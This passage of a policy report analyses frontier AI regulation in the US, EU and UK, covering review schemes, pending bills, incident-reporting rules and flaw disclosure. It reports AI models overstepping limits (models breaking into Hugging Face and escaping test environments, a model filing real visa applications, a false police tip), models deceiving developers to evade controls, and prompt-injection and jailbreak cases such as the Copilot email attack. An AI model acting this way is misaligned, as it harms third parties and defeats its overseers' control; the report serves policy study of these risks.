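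| Punishing failure | State attorneys general and the courts; federal prosecutors for criminal hacking | The Commission and national authorities | The data protection regulator, for leaks of personal data |

The EU has the most extensive powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. In California's lawsuit, if a court counted each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. That would have little effect on OpenAI, which has more to lose from the state's demand for its profits.

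Britain is strong on testing AI systems but weak on setting and enforcing requirements for them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to access a model, any power to stop one, and enforceable containment. The committee can only recommend changes, so for now AISI depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

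### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed this order on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review of frontier models:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring how well a model can hack.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
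3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The NSA director has the final say on which models the scheme covers, but not on whether a developer may release them. The order also rules out reading this part as authority for a compulsory licence, permit or pre-release clearance. This gives developers only limited protection, because Congress could still create a licence and agencies could still use powers they already have under other laws.

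An earlier draft had a review period of up to 90 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers do not take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. It also points out that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

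A review tied to the release date can also easily come too late to prevent attacks during internal tests, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The order's section on crime doesn't fill this gap, because it directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

### The unpublished framework and the task force

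The White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the beginning of August. In September it still hadn't published the framework or said when it would, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developer has to disclose the result of a review, or even that one took place. OpenAI's Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

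*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how the government handled models while it was writing the framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Roughly 100 organisations got early access to frontier models, and nobody published the criteria for choosing those organisations. The administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

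Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt "lower-cost AI software". Semafor doesn't mention open-weight models, but the exemption would probably leave most of them out, since the best ones are Chinese and compete on price. An American review could hardly compel a Chinese developer anyway. But if an American company planned to publish the weights of a cheap and capable model, the government would have good reason to review it first.

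In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Its best-known act so far is setting the deadline for hiring outside auditors under the voluntary White House accord (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

### What Congress has on the table

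Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). De Mooy credits the draft with transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. It was introduced on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and license independent organisations to check developers. The under secretary would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' own safety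 frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A federal audit office would report every year on whether the licensed organisations were still independent of the developers they check, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

Trahan's summary defines a "critical safety incident" to include loss of control over a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. This definition applies to escapes that have already happened. A duty to seal the test environment beforehand would have done more to protect Hugging Face, and this is what the British committee means by enforceable containment.

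*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack almost certainly caused far less damage, so a regulator would have to argue that it was a sign of worse to come.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

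Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October is shorter and stricter. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable standards, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Open-source models would have separate standards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Cantwell also wants an emergency line to China for serious AI incidents, like the Cold War "red phone".

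An unsigned document from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a common hazard scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger for mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the scale. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to their facilities and models.

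| Proposal | Who would check developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Independent auditors | Discussion draft from June; its frontier section led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Introduced in July, still in committee; Trahan has revised it |
| Cantwell's framework | Independent auditors and government testers | Outline only |
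| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Policy document only |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Introduced on 10 November, in committee |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations; no release without government approval | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft |

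Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act stronger than the other two newest texts, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. It would require tests before a company used a model internally and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

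None of these is law, and every bill introduced in the present Congress lapses when that Congress ends in early January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that can end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A strong law that Trump opposes is therefore unlikely, though Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as a duty to protect model weights, to attract support from both parties.

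### Nuclear plants, banks and exports

Supporters of these proposals often compare AI with industries that governments already supervise closely.

The hazard scale is based on an approach from nuclear safety. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities mainly by how much harm their radioactive material could do if it escaped, and it requires specific safeguards for each category. A similar scale would be very useful for model weights. For example, it could require RAND's SL4 for a model able to automate AI research.

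The comparison with plutonium fails because a model's hazard is harder to measure. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and it will be just as dangerous next year. A model's abilities depend on its tools, on later training and on how hard the testers try, so giving it better software could move it up a level. Unlike plutonium, a model can also be copied over the internet. An AI hazard level would have to expire after each substantial change to the model or its tools, and the test for it would need constant updating.

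The idea of resident examiners comes from both nuclear power and banking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites bank supervision as a model for evaluators based inside AI companies, who could be government staff or licensed private experts, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. The comparison fits the daily work well, because large banks and AI developers both run complicated internal systems that outsiders cannot judge from published documents. There are also few enough large banks and AI developers for a government to place a team in each.

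Bank examiners can check banks against accounting rules and capital ratios developed over decades, but AI examiners would have no equivalent yet. Examiners on site would also need the power to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen much of the trouble but hadn't made the bank fix it in time. An examiner who finds that a developer's monitoring is off must be able to stop the AI run that day.

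Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes an ambitious proposal to regulate AI companies like banks. Under Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and approve it again every ten years. The framework doesn't define an "AI company", so it may be unclear whether a furniture retailer with its own mail assistant would count as one.

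Export control is the only one of the three that the US government has already used to stop a frontier model. It suits technology with both civilian and military uses, and officials can impose it quickly. But it controls who receives a product, and most AI security problems arise before the product is released. The June order against Anthropic's models cut off Americans as well as foreigners, and an export rule would have done nothing about the agents that escaped during a test inside the United States.

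### Voluntary or binding rules?

Trump is the most important defender of voluntary rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the president has encouraged "self-policing" and sees AI as vital to global competition. The case runs roughly as follows:

1. The United States must stay ahead of China in AI.
2. Binding rules would slow American developers and leave Chinese ones alone.
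3. Developers understand their models better than officials do.
4. Developers will therefore take sensible precautions without compulsion.

The premise about China supports some binding rules. If Chinese spies can copy an American model's weights, a developer that does too little to secure them puts the American lead at risk, and a law requiring stronger security would help protect it.

Some rules slow developers more than others. Under a compulsory 30-day review, reviewers would have one or two models in hand at a time if six developers each made a major release every 110 days, the rate estimated in 2024. That is about 20 releases a year in total. If releases came three times as often, reviewers would have about five models at a time. A month's delay would be a real burden on developers, but they could reduce it by giving reviewers access before the model is finished.

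Developers know more than officials, which is a good reason to require evidence from them but does not justify leaving the decision to them. The last premise is the weakest, because even the richest developers have apparently still not clearly reached SL3.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argue the opposite in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They say that this summer's incidents showed serious danger, that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and that the government must therefore set mandatory standards. The incidents do support mandatory standards, most strongly for containment.

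Amodei wants to block models above a capability threshold but concedes that the measures for this are still in development. The best practical objection comes from Pankit Desai, who heads the security company Sequretek and points out that nobody can enforce a threshold they can't measure. This counts against capability limits, but much less against duties that an inspector can check today, such as sealing a test network, keeping monitoring on or letting testers in.

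Developers no longer defend a purely voluntary system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control, and Anthropic has drafted a bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the toughest state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law, which gives some idea of what could pass.

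The present system is less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models turned the review into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Anthropic lost its best products for 19 days, and developers that saw this will hesitate to decline an invitation from the NSA. Companies therefore already face compulsion, but no law defines their obligations or gives them a right to appeal. Binding rules on access, security and containment would be better than this, even for developers.

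### Secret or published criteria?

Semafor's article defends the secrecy of the government's model reviews but has some sympathy for critics. It argues that the government has no finished safety test to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The reviews mainly give officials a head start on new hacking abilities, which a government would want to keep private.

Another argument for secrecy is that if officials published the benchmark's questions, developers could train models to pass them, deliberately or by accident. The scores would then be a poor measure of what the models can do.

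De Mooy accepts that officials should keep some technical details secret but objects to hiding everything else. For decades, export rules have included clear, public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified. A company could tell whether the rules applied to it without learning any secrets. De Mooy wants the same for AI, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will need a review.

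The export precedent works less well than De Mooy hopes, because hacking ability has no definite measure comparable to the length of an encryption key. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training, which De Mooy concedes is only a rough screen. Developers can stay under the threshold, and later training can make a model far more capable without much computation. A published description of the ability, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without help", would work better. It is less exact than a number, but developers could test for it themselves.

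De Mooy's other requests include a fixed time limit, written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. These involve hardly any secrets, so the case for publication is much stronger. Semafor's remark that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" does not justify keeping the rules for these reviews secret.

Under one of De Mooy's proposals, a developer could release a model when the government's time to assess it runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would risk falling behind on the models that are hardest to assess. Requiring the agency to ask a judge for more time would protect both sides better.

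### An intelligence agency or a civilian body?

The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

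Some testers need clearances, because testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon or break into a military network may require information that the government can't make public. But a civilian agency can employ people who have clearances, and good hacking research doesn't always require an intelligence agency. Staff at CAISI and AISI wrote the new attacks that worked so well in the January 2025 hijacking test.

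The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to the agency as well as dangerous to American companies. This gives the agency's director competing interests in the same model. That is not evidence of misconduct, but it is a reason not to let the agency alone decide which models are dangerous, with a secret test and no published results.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a different argument, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. If a civilian agency does the testing mostly in the open, everyone can see that it remains testing, but a classified process can turn into compulsory licensing without anyone having voted for it. Ball wrote this in June, the same month Anthropic's models were shut down. OpenAI took a similar position, asking for CAISI to run compulsory evaluations but have no power to block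 a release. A regulator that could find a serious danger but only make recommendations would be in much the same position as a board committee without a veto.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only through the courts. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk on the same scale as the FRONTIER Act's, and that no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, having lost its models to an export order, but requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection for any developer. However, a regulator may not be able to show that a catastrophe is "imminent" until it is too late to prevent it.

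The best argument against the civilian option is that the agency is weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes CAISI as sidelined and short of money and talent, and notes that the July bill never mentions it. A new office in the same department might be no better. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation under the Commerce Department by law, which would at least make the center harder for an administration to neglect.

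If an agency is weak, the government should fund it properly, and different bodies can do the four public jobs. NIST could write and publish the standards. In a worked example from ARI, the examiners based inside a company are separate from a visiting team of specialists. That team comes from a national laboratory 45 days before the company starts using a new model internally, and it tests for the same danger at every developer. NSA staff could join it for the hacking tests. The examiners should report to a civilian regulator that can halt a dangerous run at once. A judge should review the halt within days, and fines should go through the courts. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would bring in private checkers later, once their market could resist capture by the developers. That sequence seems right, because a government without experienced examiners of its own would struggle to tell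 a good private auditor from a bad one.

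## Reporting AI security incidents and vulnerabilities

A government with few examiners will learn about most failures from the companies that had them. What it learns depends on which events companies must report, and older reporting rules were mostly written for cases where someone has stolen data or crashed a server.

### Vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. An incident is an event in which security has failed. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but didn't.

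Suppose customers can persuade a furniture retailer's AI assistant that a rejected refund has been approved. That is a vulnerability, even if nobody has tried it. If a thief uses it to get €300, that is an incident. If the assistant tries to pay but the refund software blocks the payment, that is a near miss.

Reporting rules should define a near miss fairly narrowly, as a case where one safeguard failed and another prevented the loss. If the retailer gets 10,000 hostile emails a year and 1% of them fool the model, reporting every attempt would produce 10,000 reports, most of which would go unread. Reporting only near misses would produce 100, and each would show where the first safeguard is weak.

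An event usually counts as an incident if it causes information or a computer system to lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. The planned US rule for critical infrastructure uses this test. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, an event must "actually jeopardize" one of the three, and the effect must be substantial.

An AI system can go badly wrong without meeting that test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised.

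In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance that better defines such cases. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

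This still leaves a gap, because the guidance doesn't count an attacker's instructions, such as a prompt injection, as the primary cause of a control incident. If a hidden instruction had made the model submit those 20 applications, the event might have met neither definition.

### Who must report what

The table shows the main reporting duties as of early December 2026. The EU AI Act has two, one for the most powerful general-purpose models and one for high-risk systems.

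| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start |
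| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | The national incident response team and ENISA, through one website | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
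| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | Most larger companies in 16 sectors, as proposed | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Final rule still under White House review on 11 November |

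The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights law; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. It doesn't apply to flaws that nobody has exploited, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*.

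New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortened the deadline. It can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*). CIRCIA passed in 2022 but still has no effect on companies. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* attributes the delay to industry concerns about scope, cost and overlap with other rules. CISA had estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply (Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*).

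The difference between New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day one probably matters less than when each starts to run. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's from when it determines or reasonably believes that one has occurred. A developer that took two months to notice an incident could therefore still report it on time in both states. Requiring developers to review logs would speed up reports more than shortening the deadline, but ETSI's standard, for example, only recommends analysing them.

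### Four cases

None of the following events has hurt anyone so far.

| Event | EU AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | California and New York | CIRCIA, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a model out of its rules | No | Only if attackers exploit a covered product | No | No |
| A developer finds poison in a dataset before training | No | No | No | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights, with no known misuse | Not clearly, but the voluntary code asks for a report | Usually not | No | Probably |
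| A model leaves its test environment | No | No | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a much greater danger | No, unless it broke into something |

When a user gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter, no information is lost and no system is down. The Cyber Resilience Act might still apply if the model is part of a product. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. This can include a stranger who tricks an assistant through an email, but not a person who tricks the assistant on their own laptop, because they have the owner's permission.

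The poisoned dataset is the clearest case that the reporting rules miss. The developer found the poison in time, so there is no product, damaged system or dangerous model. But other developers may be about to train on the same public data, and a prompt warning would let them remove the poison. If the attacker had broken into the developer's storage to plant the poison, CIRCIA might cover the break-in.

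The rules on stolen weights are the hardest to defend. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's definition is the same, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. Both laws require large developers to explain how they protect their weights, but a developer whose weights are stolen doesn't have to tell the state until someone is injured or killed, which may be a year after the theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stronger, because its signatories agree to report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

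A model's escape from its test environment is a critical safety incident in either state if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it counts only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An escape through an open internet connection, without injury or deception, would not qualify. The federal guidance covers such an escape but is voluntary. The White House task force has also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a way to do so, but its demand isn't law.

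So no binding rule in force clearly requires a report of any of the four when it causes no harm. Regulators can still ask companies about incidents. In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The request suggests that the companies' own reports had not given the Commission a full count.

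The AI Incident Reporting Act would close some of these gaps. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Developers of designated models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about stolen weights or a model that tries to evade human oversight. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious events within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The announced list of reportable incidents doesn't mention poisoned data or ordinary jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

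### Why model flaws don't fit the system for software flaws

A flaw in ordinary software usually goes through these steps:

1. A researcher tells the vendor about it privately.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw, and an authorised organisation (often the vendor) gives it a CVE identifier, a number in a public register of vulnerabilities.
3. The vendor releases a patch and lists the affected versions. If the vendor is slow, the researcher may publish anyway, often after 90 days.
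4. Users check which versions they have and install the patch.

In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free component used in many other programs, left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack. Its identifier, CVE-2021-44228, let organizations in different industries and countries look for the same flaw and know when they had fixed it.

Suppose a researcher finds a paragraph of text that makes models from five developers ignore their rules. The researcher would need to tell all five, along with everyone who has built a product on their models. One of the developers may reply that the behaviour is expected, as three companies did in April's dispute over the Model Context Protocol. Affected versions are hard to list because a provider can change a model without changing its name, and because the attack may work 30% of the time on one model and 4% on another. The developers can retrain their models,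 but a reworded paragraph may still work. The 90-day disclosure deadline also makes little sense here, since it is meant to push a vendor into releasing a fix and there may be none to release.

CVE identifiers work for flaws in a particular AI product. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw was assigned CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft blocked the attack through a change on its own servers. But language models, including those used in Copilot, still tend to follow hidden instructions.

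### Coordinated disclosure and protection for researchers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect people who report flaws, and a centre that passes each report to every affected developer. For a flaw that appears only some of the time, such a form should give the number of attempts and the success rate on each model. Otherwise developers can't tell whether retraining has helped.

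A centre for AI flaws would have a precedent in the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws that affect several vendors since 1988. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several large developers. A centre for AI flaws could send the exact wording of a jailbreak to developers privately, test their models again after an agreed period, and then publish the technique and the success rates without the wording. Customers could then compare models even when there is no patch.

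Researchers also need permission to test models. Trying to break a model's rules usually violates the provider's terms of use, so a researcher can lose the account needed for the work or face a lawsuit. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies, and it's unclear whether it covers someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous advice, since such advice may not count as a "security flaw". California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*), but this doesn't give them a right to test a model.

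The usual proposal is a safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue or ban researchers who follow published rules. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the rules must be ones a criminal would break. For example, they could require researchers to use their own accounts, stop as soon as they reach somebody else's data, and report their findings within a few days. A developer that won't offer a safe harbour even on these conditions is probably more worried about embarrassment than about crime.

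### The US clearinghouse

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. AI models now find flaws much faster, and several teams may waste time on the same one. Gold Eagle is meant to remove duplicate reports, confirm that flaws are real and have government and industry engineers fix the worst first, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). This could particularly help open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers.

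Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the programme can't order a company to fix anything. At launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit in with CISA's existing programmes (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). In August, experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). At launch, the main legal protections for companies that share threat information were authorised only until 30 September (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*), so a company should check whether they still apply before it sends anything sensitive.

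The Gold Eagle clearinghouse deals with flaws that AI finds in software. Its announced purpose does not cover flaws in AI itself, such as a weakness that lets a researcher defeat five models with one paragraph of text.

### Do reports help attackers and invite lawsuits?

A report that contains a working attack is useful to criminals, and a flaw in a model may never get a patch that makes the report safe to publish. This is a good reason not to publish every report, but a much weaker reason not to tell a regulator. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities delay passing on a notification in exceptional circumstances. A central store of reports would still attract hackers, so it shouldn't hold the exact text of an attack unless someone there needs it.

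The fear of lawsuits is harder to address. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff would want. A company that expects plaintiffs to use its report will have lawyers write it, and other companies will learn very little from it.

Aviation also struggled to share safety warnings and to get people to report mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences.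 In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports. They show which mistakes recur, but not how often, because reporting is voluntary.

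Part of this would transfer to AI. A neutral body could collect near misses, including poisoned datasets and harmless escapes, and regulators could agree not to use a prompt and honest report as grounds for fining the developer. The protection should exclude serious incidents, as the pilots' protection excludes crashes.

Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone who follows the news could guess which developer's model had applied for visas. AI reports therefore need legal limits on how others can use them. Under CIRCIA, a report that a company files already can't be used as evidence in court, although the company's logs and emails still can. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws contain no such limit.

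Staying silent carries legal risks too. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the claim that the company publicly reported only some of its losses of control. A developer that had filed a protected report from the start could more easily show that it had hidden nothing from the authorities.
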